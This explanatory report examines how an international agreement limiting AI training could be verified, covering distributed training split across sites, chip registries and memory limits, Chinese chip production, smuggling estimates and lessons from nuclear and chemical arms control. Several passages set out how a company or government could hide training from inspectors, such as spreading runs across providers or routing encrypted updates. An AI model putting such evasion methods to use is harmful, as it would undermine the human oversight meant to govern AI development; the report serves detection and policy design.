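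A company could try something similar by dividing a training run among several cloud providers, so that each sees only a small job. Kryś and colleagues call this compute structuring, after the practice of splitting bank deposits to avoid reporting rules. Cloud providers could look for it by checking their customers' identities and sharing information, but progress on both has been slow.

### What a cheater would still have to hide

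Spreading a training run over many sites increases the number of chips it needs, because the separate copies of the model drift apart and the chips lose time communicating. The chips leave the same gap in sales records whether they sit in one building or a hundred. Kryś and colleagues therefore expect export controls on chips to remain useful. They suggest extending the controls to the networking equipment that links chips within a server and to the speed of chips' memory.

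Private buyers in market economies would also have trouble hiding very large chip purchases from auditors, who already look for payments split to avoid attention. Financial records would reveal less about a state programme, because a government can hide the spending in a secret budget.

More sites also mean more people who know about the project, such as electricians, technicians and purchasing staff. If each person had a 0.5 percent chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance of at least one report that year would be about 10 percent with 20 people and about 92 percent with 500. These numbers are illustrative and assume that people decide independently. A government that can vet its workers and punish their families could make reports much less likely.

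A secret run also has to stay hidden until it finishes. Developers today have little reason to train for more than about four and a half months, because a run that started later with better chips, better algorithms and more money would overtake theirs. Rahman estimates that if an agreement slowed all of this progress, the longest worthwhile run would be about two years. A longer run would give inspectors more time to find the project, but it would also need fewer chips at once. A cheater could shorten the run only by buying more hardware and operating more sites, which would make the project easier to notice.

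### Why monitoring the internet would not help much

Inspectors would struggle to detect this training by monitoring the updates sent between sites, because most internet traffic is encrypted and an outside observer would see only how much data moves and where it goes. Low-communication training can run on an ordinary broadband connection, and its operators can vary the timing and route of the updates, which don't have to arrive immediately. Rahman rates this kind of monitoring as very ineffective against both private groups and governments, though he says more research might lead to a better method. A cap on connection speeds would make the training more expensive, but it would have to apply to everyone.

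Inspectors at a known data center have an easier job because they can measure the traffic leaving the building. But low-communication training weakens some safeguards even there. For example, Plan A limits the data that each rack of chips can send. That limit would have to be much stricter to stop training in which racks exchange small updates every half hour than to stop ordinary training.

### Registries, memory limits, informants and inspections

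MIRI has proposed an agreement under which owners would register any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s. The agreement would also prohibit networks of smaller clusters from training together, but inspectors who found one such cluster might be unable to prove that it belonged to a network. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) therefore proposes that owners also register any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of the fast memory used in AI chips, the amount in 16 H100s.

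A site's memory limits the size of the model it can hold. Some chips have a lot of memory for their speed, so a limit on computing power alone would let a small site train a surprisingly large model. MIRI calculates that adding a memory limit would force a cheater to run five times as many sites and would nearly double the cost of a frontier-scale run. Rahman puts the extra cost at about 50 percent for a run of 10²⁵ FLOP. The memory limit wouldn't prevent the training, but more sites would mean more purchases and more potential informants.

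The rule would affect few ordinary users, since most research workstations and single servers fall below its limits. A machine with eight B200s slightly exceeds both, so every participant in Covenant-72B would have had to register.

Rahman also rated other measures, as the table shows. The ratings are judgements, and nobody has tested the measures against a real attempt.

| Measure | Against private groups | Against governments | Burden on others |
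|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry with location checks | High | Medium | Low |
| Whistleblower programmes | High | Low | Very low |
| Memory limit on unregistered clusters | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Short-notice inspections | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Monitoring internet traffic | Very low | Very low | Medium |
| Caps on connection speed | High | Low | Extreme |

Whistleblower programmes could start immediately, because they need no new hardware. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays informants 10 to 30 percent of the penalties that result from their reports, and the Senate has passed a bill to similarly reward people who report chip smuggling. Such rewards are less useful against a foreign government, whose employees may have no safe way to report or collect the money.

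Short-notice inspections, which arms control treaties already use, could uncover equipment or records at one site that lead inspectors to others. Inspectors would need to visit the suspected sites at about the same time. Otherwise the operators could move or destroy evidence, or keep training at the remaining sites, since the newest training methods can continue after losing some sites.

MIRI concludes that with all these measures in place, a cheater would be highly unlikely to keep such a network secret. Rahman's ratings support that conclusion better for a company than for a government, since Rahman rates no measure above medium against a state. The measures could still work well together, but only if they fail for different reasons. A government that controls its own customs records, police and press might defeat several of them at once.

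The registry does the most to limit the size of a hidden network, because every site needs chips. Chips that report their location would strengthen it, but most chips already in use can't report theirs, and a cheater could combine old unregistered chips with newer ones. The registry's effectiveness would therefore depend on how many existing chips inspectors could find at the start of an agreement and whether they could track new ones from the factory.

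## How concentrated chip manufacturing is and how long that may last

Tracking new chips is practical only while a handful of factories make nearly all of them. *How to Catch a GPU* predicts that this concentration will last for the coming years. The main threat to it is that companies in China are trying to build the whole supply chain themselves.

### Where the supply chain narrows

An advanced AI chip is a package of several parts. Logic dies, pieces of silicon up to about 3 centimetres across, do the calculations. Stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) sit beside the dies and supply data fast enough to keep them running.

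Production starts with a lithography machine, which uses light to print circuits on a silicon wafer. The densest circuits require extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only the Dutch company ASML makes machines that use it. TSMC of Taiwan produces almost all advanced logic chips. Three companies make nearly all high-bandwidth memory (HBM): SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, and Micron in the United States. A packaging plant then mounts the logic dies and memory on a base with thousands of tiny connections. TSMC's version of this step, called CoWoS, has no rival with similar scale or yield (the share of units that work).

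| Step | Main suppliers | What inspectors could count | What the count would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| EUV lithography | ASML | Machines delivered, and where they are | Chips made with older machines |
| Advanced logic | TSMC | Wafers started, working dies and scrap | Working dies passed off as scrap |
| HBM | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | Stacks shipped to each buyer | Chips that use other kinds of memory |
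| Advanced packaging | TSMC | Finished chips and their serial numbers | Dies and memory packaged elsewhere |

Inspectors could check these counts against each other. Nvidia's Blackwell chips each contain two large logic dies and eight stacks of HBM. If a packaging plant reports making a million of these chips, it should have received about two million working dies and eight million stacks, plus some for packages that failed. If the memory makers had shipped it 8.4 million stacks, inspectors would want to see the other 400,000, enough for 50,000 more chips. To hide the difference, a cheater would need false records from several companies in different countries.

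Inspectors can count a plant's working dies only as accurately as they know its yield, the share of dies that work. Suppose a plant starts 10,000 wafers, each with room for 100 dies, and half of the million dies work. If the plant claimed a yield of 45 percent, it could write off 50,000 working dies as scrap and divert them. Inspectors would have to test the scrap or watch the plant destroy it. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel*, an older analysis from an American think tank, predicts that China will keep its manufacturing capacity and yields secret.

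Enforcing a fixed limit on training runs would also require very accurate chip counts. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia will sell about 5.9 million AI chips in 2026, with the combined computing power of 23 million H100s. If inspectors lost track of 1 percent of them, the missing chips could carry out seven 90-day training runs of 10²⁶ FLOP each at once.

Counting lithography machines is less precise because it measures how much a plant could make, not how much it made. But a manufacturer has to install the machines long before it ships any chips, so machine deliveries give early warning of new capacity. Counting EUV machines doesn't help estimate China's output, because Chinese manufacturers make chips without them.

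### China's own supply chain

Huawei designs China's leading AI chips, the Ascend series, and increasingly relies on the Chinese manufacturer SMIC to produce them. American export controls prevent SMIC from buying EUV machines, so it uses older deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines and prints each dense layer in several passes, which is slower and more expensive. SMIC's best process in mass production fits about half as many transistors into a given area as the one TSMC uses for Nvidia's new Rubin chips.

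Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025. The 2026 chips will together have the computing power of about 880,000 H100s, less than 4 percent of the computing power Nvidia will ship.

Outsiders have underestimated Huawei's production before. CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* made a deliberately very generous assumption of 800,000 chips in 2025, which it described as double the highest public estimates. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* put shipments that year at 805,000. Underestimating production by half hardly affects the comparison with Nvidia, but inspectors who did so would miss hundreds of thousands of chips.

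Memory currently limits Huawei's production more than logic does. Epoch AI estimates that only 240,000 of the chips Huawei produces in 2026 will use Chinese high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Another 510,000 will use foreign HBM that Chinese companies stockpiled before American controls took effect in December 2024 or smuggled in. The stockpile once exceeded 10 million stacks, and Epoch AI expects it to run out this year.

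The remaining 750,000 chips appear to use LPDDR, a cheaper and slower memory, instead of HBM. They can do as many calculations per second as Huawei's HBM version but receive data from memory less than half as fast. Huawei intends them for the part of inference in which a model reads a user's request, and it has not published plans to use LPDDR more widely. Still, inspectors who tracked chips by counting HBM would already miss half of Huawei's production.

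Foreign parts also reached Huawei despite the small number of suppliers. When analysts took apart an Ascend 910C, Huawei's main chip in 2025, they found logic dies from TSMC and memory from Samsung or SK Hynix. Concentrated manufacturing made it possible to track those parts, but nobody was counting them all the way to their final users.

### Why falling behind Nvidia does not settle the matter

For an agreement with a fixed limit on training compute, the important question is how quickly a factory outside the inspectors' reach could make enough chips for one forbidden run, though most research on Chinese chips is about whether Huawei can catch up with Nvidia. A 90-day run of 10²⁶ FLOP needs 32,000 H100-equivalents, which Huawei can make in two weeks at its 2026 rate of production. If it could use only Chinese HBM, it would need a little over three months.

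These figures probably overstate how well Huawei's chips perform in practice, because they use the speeds on its specification sheets. According to Epoch AI, the Chinese company DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips but went back to Nvidia's, even though Huawei had sent engineers to help. But better software can make the same chips more useful, and a government would have strong reasons to invest in it.

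The published forecasts, arranged by date, expect China to remain far behind while producing more and more computing power:

- **2027:** CFR expects Huawei's total computing output to fall to 2 percent of Nvidia's, even if it makes four million chips that year.
- **2028:** SemiAnalysis expects CXMT, China's largest memory maker, to devote 100,000 wafers a month to HBM, compared with 5,000 at the end of 2025. From these figures, Epoch AI calculates that Huawei could make about 1 million H100-equivalents a year with Chinese HBM alone, or roughly 1 percent of Nvidia's output.
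- **2030:** On optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory production, Epoch AI calculates that Huawei could make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents a year. Huawei also plans its first Ascend chip with stacked layers of logic, a way to fit more transistors into the same area without EUV.
- **After 2030:** Epoch AI expects Chinese EUV machines to arrive. Until at least the end of the decade, it expects SMIC to be unable to make circuits denser than TSMC's 5-nanometre generation.

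The date for Chinese EUV is the most uncertain. CSIS reported that Huawei was testing a prototype and aimed to make 5-nanometre chips with it by 2026, with volume production in 2027. SMIC still relies on DUV machines, so Huawei seems to have missed the 2026 target. But CSIS also warns that the United States might learn of a major Chinese advance only one or two years afterwards, so forecasts based on public information can't rule out that one has already happened.

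Even the modest forecast for 2028 is enough to undermine a fixed limit when combined with better algorithms. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, a capability that takes 32,000 H100s running for 90 days today will, two years from now, take about 3,600 running for the same time. A Chinese supply chain with no foreign memory would then need little more than a day to make enough chips for the run.

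### Checking production against known data centers

Inspectors could also compare the number of chips a country has made with the number they can find in its data centers. Epoch AI's November 2026 study of Huawei's Horinger site suggests how much this would reveal. Builders began clearing the land in October 2023. The first building was running by June 2025, with an estimated 19,000 H100-equivalents, and the site had 81,000 by August 2026. Epoch AI projects 104,000 by the end of this year and 141,000 by early 2028.

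Horinger accounts for a small part of Huawei's production. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that China has acquired about 1.25 million Ascend 910B and 910C chips, the two models that Epoch AI believes Horinger uses. Together these chips have the computing power of about 700,000 H100s, and Horinger holds at most 12 percent of that total. Inspectors would have to find the rest elsewhere. A single site of this size took nearly two years to start operating.

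The number of chips inside is also partly guesswork. Epoch AI's figure for a building due in 2028 is 76,000 chips, which assumes a reported capacity of 100,000 and 76 percent of racks in use, the rate reported for the surrounding area. If every rack were full, the building would hold 24,000 more. A comparison of this kind might show that a large part of a country's production was missing, but it couldn't confirm that a few tens of thousands of chips were where their owner claimed.

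### More factories inside an agreement, or one outside it

Manufacturing is spreading within the existing group of suppliers too. TSMC now makes advanced chips in Arizona as well as Taiwan, and Japan is funding a new manufacturer, Rapidus. Epoch AI expects three more Chinese companies, XMC, JHICC and Swaysure, to join CXMT in making HBM in meaningful quantities by 2030.

If an agreement covers all of these plants, the extra ones mainly add work for inspectors. Suppose the world makes 30 million H100-equivalents a year in ten plants, and inspectors fail to account for 0.1 percent of them, or 30,000. If 20 plants make the same total and inspectors are just as accurate, they still miss 30,000. They need more staff, and there are more managers a cheater could bribe, but each plant has its own records, and inspectors can close one whose records don't add up.

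Inspectors would miss everything made at a plant outside the agreement. If that plant produced just 1 percent of the world's chips, it would add 300,000 untracked H100-equivalents a year, ten times as many as inspectors lose track of at all the other plants combined. It could also keep supplying a hidden project with spare parts and newer chips, so the project's computing capacity would no longer shrink as its chips aged.

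SMIC's plants are not secret, and an agreement between the United States and China would presumably cover them. But China might refuse access to some of them, or leave the agreement with a working supply chain of its own. *How to Catch a GPU* recommends tracking manufacturing equipment as well as chips, in case secret plants for simpler chips become practical. In China, that tracking would have to include DUV machines, many of which the country already owns.

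### What smuggling reveals about tracking

American export controls have been an unplanned test of how well governments can track chips after they leave the factory. Epoch AI estimates that 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents were smuggled into China through 2025, with a median of 660,000, or about 3 percent of the world's AI computing power at the time. That is twice the share of chips that Plan A predicts governments will miss.

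Epoch AI reached this figure in two ways. One was to add up the chips that indictments and news reports describe as diverted or missing, which came to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch then lowered this total to allow for false allegations and chips that never reached China, and raised it to allow for undetected smuggling. It assumed, partly by analogy with tax evasion, that between 10 and 80 percent of smuggling is detected, with a median of 25 percent. This gave a median estimate of about 530,000 H100-equivalents.

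The other method started from the market inside China, where selling these chips is legal. Journalists had found dozens of sellers, some of whom described orders for hundreds or thousands of chips. The researchers multiplied the likely number of sellers by the likely sales of each, then added an allowance for buyers who arrange their own imports, which gave an estimate of about 700,000 chips.

The two methods roughly agree, which is encouraging, but both depend on guesses about how much smuggling reporters and prosecutors missed. Other estimates add less support than their number suggests because they are not independent. CNAS's *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2025) estimates that 10,000 to several hundred thousand chips were smuggled in 2024. ChinaTalk used that work to estimate a total of about 452,000 H100-equivalents, and Epoch AI borrowed CNAS's method for counting sellers.

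Two cases make up almost 90% of the alleged total. In the larger case, US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia hardware. When the case became public, ChinaTalk's median estimate for 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000. The other case involves Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore that had reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips. Nvidia catalogued the equivalent of about 86,000 at the company's sites, and nobody has established where the other 50,000 went. The allegations in both cases remain largely unproven.

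The Megaspeed case also suggests that simple checks can work. Someone compared import records with a count of the hardware, as a treaty inspectorate would do routinely. Customs data allow a similar comparison between countries. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of exports to China. The gap is consistent with about $3 billion of smuggled chips. This check worked because Chinese customs officials recorded the imports, which they would have little reason to do for a secret government project.

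So smuggling is an imperfect guide to how many chips would go missing under an agreement. Nobody had registered each chip at the factory or checked it regularly afterwards, and a treaty could require both. But the smugglers were mostly private dealers, whereas a government determined to cheat could use its customs service, intelligence agencies and its own factories.

A register of where chips are would also have missed the largest part of the computing power available to China, which comes from chips that Chinese companies use remotely in other countries. ChinaTalk estimates that these chips provide about 1 million H100-equivalents, more than domestic production (904,000), legal imports (460,000) or smuggling. It estimates the total at about 2.8 million, with a 90 percent range of 1.8 to 4.8 million.

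### The chips sold before tracking begins

Even perfect tracking of new chips would leave those already sold. Suppose yearly sales of computing power keep growing 2.5-fold, as they have recently. The total sold to date then grows at the same rate, so after t years the chips from before tracking make up this share of the total:

share = 1 / 2.5ᵗ

Chips made before inspections began would account for 40 percent of the world's computing power after one year, 16 percent after two and about 6 percent after three. By then, inspectors would know the origin of nearly all the world's computing power, even if they never found any of the older chips.

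But chips made before tracking starts would still exist. Suppose it starts when the world has 20 million H100-equivalents, roughly the total at the end of 2025, and a government has hidden 1 percent of them. The table shows what those 200,000 H100-equivalents could do if an agreement bans a capability that initially takes 10²⁶ FLOP and algorithmic efficiency triples every year.

| Years after tracking starts | World total (H100-equivalents) | Share sold before tracking | Hidden share | H100s needed for a banned 90-day run | Banned runs the hidden chips could do at once |
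|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 million | 100% | 1% | 32,000 | 6 |
| 1 | 50 million | 40% | 0.4% | 10,700 | 19 |
| 2 | 125 million | 16% | 0.16% | 3,600 | 56 |
| 3 | 313 million | 6% | 0.06% | 1,200 | 169 |

As hidden chips become a smaller share of the total, they pose less of a threat to an agreement meant to preserve a lead. But a ban on a fixed capability becomes less safe each year, even if nobody hides more chips.

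These shares depend on continued growth. Epoch AI forecasts growth for Nvidia from 23 million H100-equivalents in 2026 to nearly 100 million in 2028, or about 2.1-fold a year. At that rate, the old chips would still make up 11 percent of the total after three years. If an agreement held yearly sales at their level when it began, the old chips' share would be 36 percent, and if it stopped production altogether, their share would stay at 100 percent. The strictest agreements would therefore depend most on finding chips that manufacturers had already sold.

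Delay is harmful for the same reason. At 2.5-fold annual growth, waiting one more year to start tracking would raise the number of untracked chips from 20 million H100-equivalents to 50 million. A cheater who hid 1 percent of them would then have 500,000.

### How long old chips last

Hidden chips eventually fail, but probably too slowly to solve the problem. If every interruption in Meta's Llama 3 training run had meant one dead chip, the H100s would have failed at a rate of about 17 percent a year. That is a rough upper limit for one large cluster, because software, networks and other equipment caused many of the interruptions.

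At 17 percent a year, 39 percent of the chips would still work after five years. At an illustrative 5 percent, 77 percent would. What matters for a fixed ban is whether chips fail faster than the number needed for a violation falls. If the compute needed falls by a factor of a each year, the failure rate would have to exceed:

1 − 1/a

If algorithmic progress makes training 1.5 times as efficient each year, which is near the bottom of the published estimates, 33 percent of hidden chips would have to fail every year to cancel it out. If efficiency triples each year, 67 percent would have to fail. Even at the slower rate of progress and with 17 percent of chips failing every year, 200,000 hidden H100s could do about 19 banned runs at once after five years, compared with 6 at the start.

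Commercial replacement schedules are a poor guide to how long a cheater could keep chips running. Companies usually replace working chips because newer ones do more for the same electricity. A government that couldn't buy newer chips would have to keep using its old ones. ChinaTalk's count of China's computing power still includes chips that went on sale in 2020. When companies replace chips, inspectors would also have to track the old ones to their next owner or see them destroyed.

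Old chips would still cause a hidden project some trouble, beyond needing extra power. Nvidia would not repair smuggled hardware, and according to ChinaTalk, it is unclear how well other engineers could. A project could use some of its chips for spare parts, but its cluster would then be smaller.

### Export controls and supply-chain pacts

Export controls have helped keep advanced manufacturing concentrated. Without EUV machines, SMIC has had to use a slower and more expensive process. Controls on HBM have restricted Huawei's production since its stockpile began to run down.

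The same controls give China a reason to replace every foreign supplier. Nvidia told investors that it was "effectively foreclosed" from China's data center market, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*. Bernstein analysts think Nvidia's share of Chinese AI chip sales could fall from 66 percent in 2024 to about 8 percent in the coming years. Beijing has contributed to this shift by telling Chinese technology companies to limit their use of Nvidia hardware to operations abroad. American officials can observe Nvidia's supply chain but not Huawei's, so they see less of China's chip supply as sales move to Huawei.

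An agreement might slow this shift by letting China buy foreign chips if it lets inspectors track them. Chinese leaders would have to weigh that offer against the risk of depending on suppliers that have cut them off before.

The newest pact strengthens cooperation among the existing suppliers. On 15 November 2026, the United States and nine other countries signed the San Francisco Declaration, which is meant to protect AI supply chains. The declaration is part of Pax Silica, a US initiative begun in December 2025. ITIF's *Pax Silica Timeline* (2026) counts 25 signatories to the initiative's founding declaration by August. The EU joined in June, according to the European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026).

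The new declaration provides for five working groups, one of them on supply-chain cooperation. Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026) notes that the declaration imposes no trade bans or treaty obligations. Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* similarly criticized the original initiative as a statement of intent with no new semiconductor policy.

A cargo verification system planned by the United States could help track chips. The US would spend up to $50 million on it, starting in Panama, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains as Questions Remain* (2026). The system would use cryptography to confirm what a shipment contains and AI to compare customs declarations with shipping records. Applications closed in August, but by mid-November the outlet had found no evidence that anyone had received the money or started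 work.

The ten signatories include South Korea and the United States, home to the three leading HBM makers, but not Taiwan or the Netherlands, where ASML is based. The Dutch government was expected to sign within days, along with Germany, Sweden and the European Commission, according to 观察者网's *美国联合9国签署AI供应链安全宣言，欧盟准备跟进* (2026), a Chinese report that cites the *Financial Times*. Taiwan has supported Pax Silica, according to the Stimson Center's *All-In on AI*.

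China is outside the pact and regards it as hostile. *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), published in the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, calls it an exclusive circle that is blockading the AI supply chain. The signatories could build a good register of their own chips without China, but a mutual agreement with China would also require Chinese officials to check production in countries that have joined a pact aimed at depending less on China. Taiwan would be the hardest case, because TSMC makes most of its advanced chips there and Beijing claims the island as its territory.

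## How verification changed over decades of nuclear and chemical arms control

AI inspectors would face problems that arms control officials have worked on since the 1950s. Those officials had to detect small violations from far away, find undeclared sites, track goods leaving a factory and persuade rivals to let inspectors in. They got much better at some of these tasks, but they also lost abilities they had relied on for years, even though their instruments still worked.

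### Nuclear test bans

In July 1958, experts from the Western and Soviet blocs met in Geneva to discuss how to police a ban on nuclear tests. They agreed that explosions in the air or the sea were easy to detect. A deep underground explosion was much harder to recognise, because distant stations would pick up only seismic waves, which earthquakes also produce. The experts had data from only one underground nuclear test, the American Rainier explosion of 1957, which had a yield of 1.7 kilotons (equivalent to 1,700 tonnes of TNT).

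*Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (Richards and Zavales, 1996) describes how much the proposed networks differed. The Soviet side wanted 100 to 110 monitoring posts around the world. Two American physicists calculated that identifying 90 percent of events of 1 kiloton or more would take about 650 stations. The conference settled on a British compromise of 160 to 170 posts on land and ten ships, which was supposed to identify 90 percent of events of 5 kilotons or more. The unidentified events would need inspections, which the Soviets estimated at about 20 a year and the Americans at about 100.

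The experts planned to tell explosions from earthquakes by the direction in which the ground first moved. An explosion pushes outward on all sides, so every distant station should record an upward movement first. An earthquake pushes in some directions and pulls in others, so some stations should record a downward movement first. In practice, background noise often hid the first movement.

American officials soon became much more pessimistic. In January 1959 they announced that new tests in Nevada showed the planned network would reliably identify only explosions of about 20 kilotons or more. A US Air Force seismologist told Congress that the Soviet Union and China had 100 to 500 earthquakes a year that looked like 5-kiloton explosions. By the early 1970s, seismologists knew the true number was close to zero. Another researcher calculated that a cheater could weaken the seismic signal by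 a factor of up to 300 by setting off the bomb in a large underground cavity, a technique called decoupling.

The dispute then narrowed to the number of inspections on Soviet territory. The United States had asked for 20 a year and came down to between 8 and 10, while the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered 2 or 3. By early 1963 the United States was asking for seven and the Soviet Union was offering three, according to *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026). Daley points out that both numbers reflected how much doubt each government would accept, rather than seismology. Moscow also regarded inspectors as likely spies.

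The treaty the two sides signed that summer banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground, and it had no provisions for inspection. Over the next three decades, the nuclear powers carried out more than 1,500 underground tests, about one a week.

Detection improved quickly once governments paid for it. Before 1960, the US government spent about $0.7 million a year on basic seismology. It raised this to about $18 million on the recommendation of an expert panel. Researchers set up about 125 standard stations around the world and learned to recognise explosions more reliably by comparing waves that travel through the Earth's interior with waves that travel along its surface. In Nevada, the surface waves from earthquakes were on average more than six times as large as those from explosions with equally strong interior waves. By the late 1960s, monitoring had reached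 the standard that the United States wanted in 1963, although nobody had built the Geneva network.

| Date of estimate | Smallest explosion | Monitoring network |
|---|---|---|
| 1958 | 5 kilotons | Planned network of 160–170 land posts and 10 ships |
| 1959 | 20 kilotons | The same plan, reassessed after new tests |
| 2012 | 0.2 kilotons | Global seismic monitoring, with 264 certified treaty stations of all types by early 2011 |
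| 2026 | 0.5 kilotons | 307 certified facilities out of a planned 337 |

The two recent figures measure different things. The National Research Council's *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2012) gives 0.2 kilotons as the smallest explosion that global monitoring would detect and locate with 90 percent confidence. In regions with closer stations, the figure was about 0.02 kilotons. CTBTO (2026), which runs the treaty's monitoring network, gives 0.5 kilotons for explosions whose signals it can identify as consistent with a nuclear test.

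That network has detected all six of North Korea's declared tests. According to the Arms Control Association, 22 seismic stations picked up the first one in 2006 and located it to within an area of 880 square kilometres. In 2013, 94 stations picked up the third and narrowed the area to 181 square kilometres, partly because North Korea's bombs had become larger. The CTBTO reports that after the 2006 test, a station in Canada, 7,500 kilometres away, also detected traces of radioactive xenon, which confirmed that the explosion was nuclear.

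Decoupling has proved less useful to cheaters than early calculations implied. National Academies researchers estimate that across much of the northern hemisphere, a cheater would have to keep even a fully decoupled test below 1 kiloton to hold the chance of detection to 10 percent or less.

Very small explosions still cause disputes. In February 2026 a US official said that China had carried out a secret test on 22 June 2020 with a seismic magnitude of about 2.75, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*. China denies it. The CTBTO confirms that its stations recorded two very small events 12 seconds apart, but says it can't determine their cause from this data alone. JIIA's *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test* (2026) notes that the events were more than 100 kilometres from China's test site at Lop Nur. Connecticut Public (2026) reported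 that an outside expert told NPR the evidence was not conclusive.

The National Research Council's formula for Lop Nur equates a magnitude of 2.75 with an unmuffled explosion of roughly 20 tonnes. A test of several hundred tonnes could have produced such a weak signal only if China had muffled it. Inspectors might find out what happened by searching the area, but the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty allows that only after it enters into force. The treaty opened for signature in 1996 and still needs ratification by nine more states.

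### Nuclear safeguards after Iraq

States that join the Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons must accept International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks, called safeguards, on all their nuclear material. Before 1991, inspectors in Iraq could visit only agreed points in the facilities that Iraq had declared, and they learned little about anywhere else. *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional* (Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and colleagues, 2010) reports that Iraq carried out some of its secret weapons work in buildings next to the ones inspectors were visiting.

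The IAEA discovered the programme only after Iraq lost the Gulf War and had to accept much broader inspections. Even then, according to an IAEA account, inspectors relied on leads from national intelligence agencies when searching for a suspected centrifuge plant.

Two reforms followed. Inspectors made wider use of environmental sampling, in which they wipe surfaces with a cloth and a laboratory analyses the dust. Uranium particles can show how highly enriched the uranium was, sometimes years later. In 1997, the IAEA's board also approved the Additional Protocol, a model agreement that gives inspectors access to every building on a nuclear site, more information about a country's nuclear industry, and the right to take samples elsewhere.

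Rosenthal and colleagues attribute the agreement partly to strong American leadership and partly to shared alarm about Iraq, which had no influence over the talks after its defeat. Countries that wanted tougher inspections also compromised with those worried about the cost to industry. The IAEA had proposed that states report imports and exports of nuclear equipment and that inspectors verify the reports. The final protocol requires reports only of exports, with no systematic verification.

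States also had to accept the protocol individually. By June 2025, 28 years after its approval, 144 of the 191 states with safeguards agreements had brought it into force, according to IAEA figures. Even in those states, inspectors don't always reach a firm conclusion. In 2024, 137 states had both the protocol and a comprehensive safeguards agreement. The IAEA concluded that all nuclear material in 75 of them remained in peaceful use, but for 61 states it could vouch only for the declared material.

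Better analysis can reveal a discrepancy without giving inspectors the access to resolve it. In 1992, IAEA samples indicated that North Korea had separated plutonium more often than it admitted. When inspectors asked to see two suspected waste sites, North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the treaty. PNNL, an American national laboratory, cites both North Korea and Iraq as reasons for the reforms of the 1990s.

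Verification is much easier when a government wants inspectors to succeed, as South Africa's case shows. The country built seven nuclear devices, secretly dismantled them by 1991 and declared them in 1993, according to SIPRI (2023). It then opened its sites and records, so inspectors could compare its account with the remaining material.

Inspectors can lose access quickly, as they did in Iran. The IAEA stopped its verification work there when Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites on 13 June 2025, according to an IAEA report (2025), and Iran's parliament soon voted to suspend cooperation. By November inspectors had returned to many of the undamaged facilities, but the agency's director general told its board that they had not regained full access (IAEA, 2025). The United States and Israel began new strikes on Iran on 28 February 2026, according to *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us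 About Military AI* (Tefera, Kumar and colleagues, 2026).

### Centrifuges, the nearest precedent for shrinking compute needs

Nuclear inspectors have already dealt with a technology, the gas centrifuge, that made it possible to violate an agreement with a smaller plant. Uranium must be enriched before it can fuel a bomb, which means raising its share of the isotope uranium-235. In the early Cold War, most enrichment plants used gaseous diffusion, which pumps uranium gas through thousands of porous barriers. America's first such plant, K-25 in Tennessee, occupied a building about half a mile long. A gas centrifuge enriches uranium by spinning the gas at very high speed, so that the heavier uranium-238 collects near the wall.

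Engineers measure enrichment in separative work units. Making enough highly enriched uranium for one bomb from natural uranium takes roughly 5,000 of them. Diffusion uses about 2,400 kilowatt-hours per unit and modern centrifuges use about 50, though older centrifuges need more. Doing that work over a year would therefore draw about 1.4 megawatts with diffusion and 30 kilowatts with modern centrifuges, about as much as 30 H100s.

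Satellites became a less reliable way to find enrichment plants. An Iranian exile group revealed the Natanz plant in 2002, and American, British and French leaders revealed a second plant, inside a mountain at Fordow, in 2009. In 2010 North Korea showed the American scientist Siegfried Hecker a centrifuge hall at Yongbyon, one of the most closely watched nuclear sites in the world. North Korean engineers said the hall held 2,000 centrifuges.

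Air sampling does not solve the problem either. Washington Institute analysts estimate that it can detect a small enrichment plant from about 30 kilometres away, depending on the weather. A circle of that radius covers about 2,800 square kilometres, so covering Iran would require at least 580 sampling stations.

But large plants had not always been easy to find. Before 1991, Iraq relied mainly on electromagnetic separation, a bulky 1940s method that uses even more power than centrifuges, and foreign intelligence agencies still failed to recognise the programme. Plants above the detection floor can be missed if analysts aren't looking for the right kind of building.

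As plants shrank, inspectors put more effort into tracking what goes into them. Under the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, they monitored the production of centrifuge rotors and the supply of uranium ore. AI researchers recommend tracking chips from the factory for the same reason. Gaps in monitoring weaken this approach. Iran stopped this monitoring in 2021, and the IAEA later said it had lost "continuity of knowledge" about how many centrifuges Iran had made. Inspectors who return after such a gap can count the machines they are shown, but they can't be sure how many more exist. A one-year gap in tracking Huawei's output at its 2026 rate would leave about 880,000 H100-equivalents unaccounted for.

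### Chemical weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has unusually strong inspection rules. Members declare their weapons and destroy them while inspectors watch. Inspectors also make routine visits to ordinary chemical plants, 241 a year before the pandemic. During these visits, the host state can cover equipment and restrict access to protect trade secrets.

The system worked for declared weapons, though slowly. Members declared about 72,000 tonnes of chemical agents. The United States destroyed the last of them in July 2023, 16 years after the original deadline.

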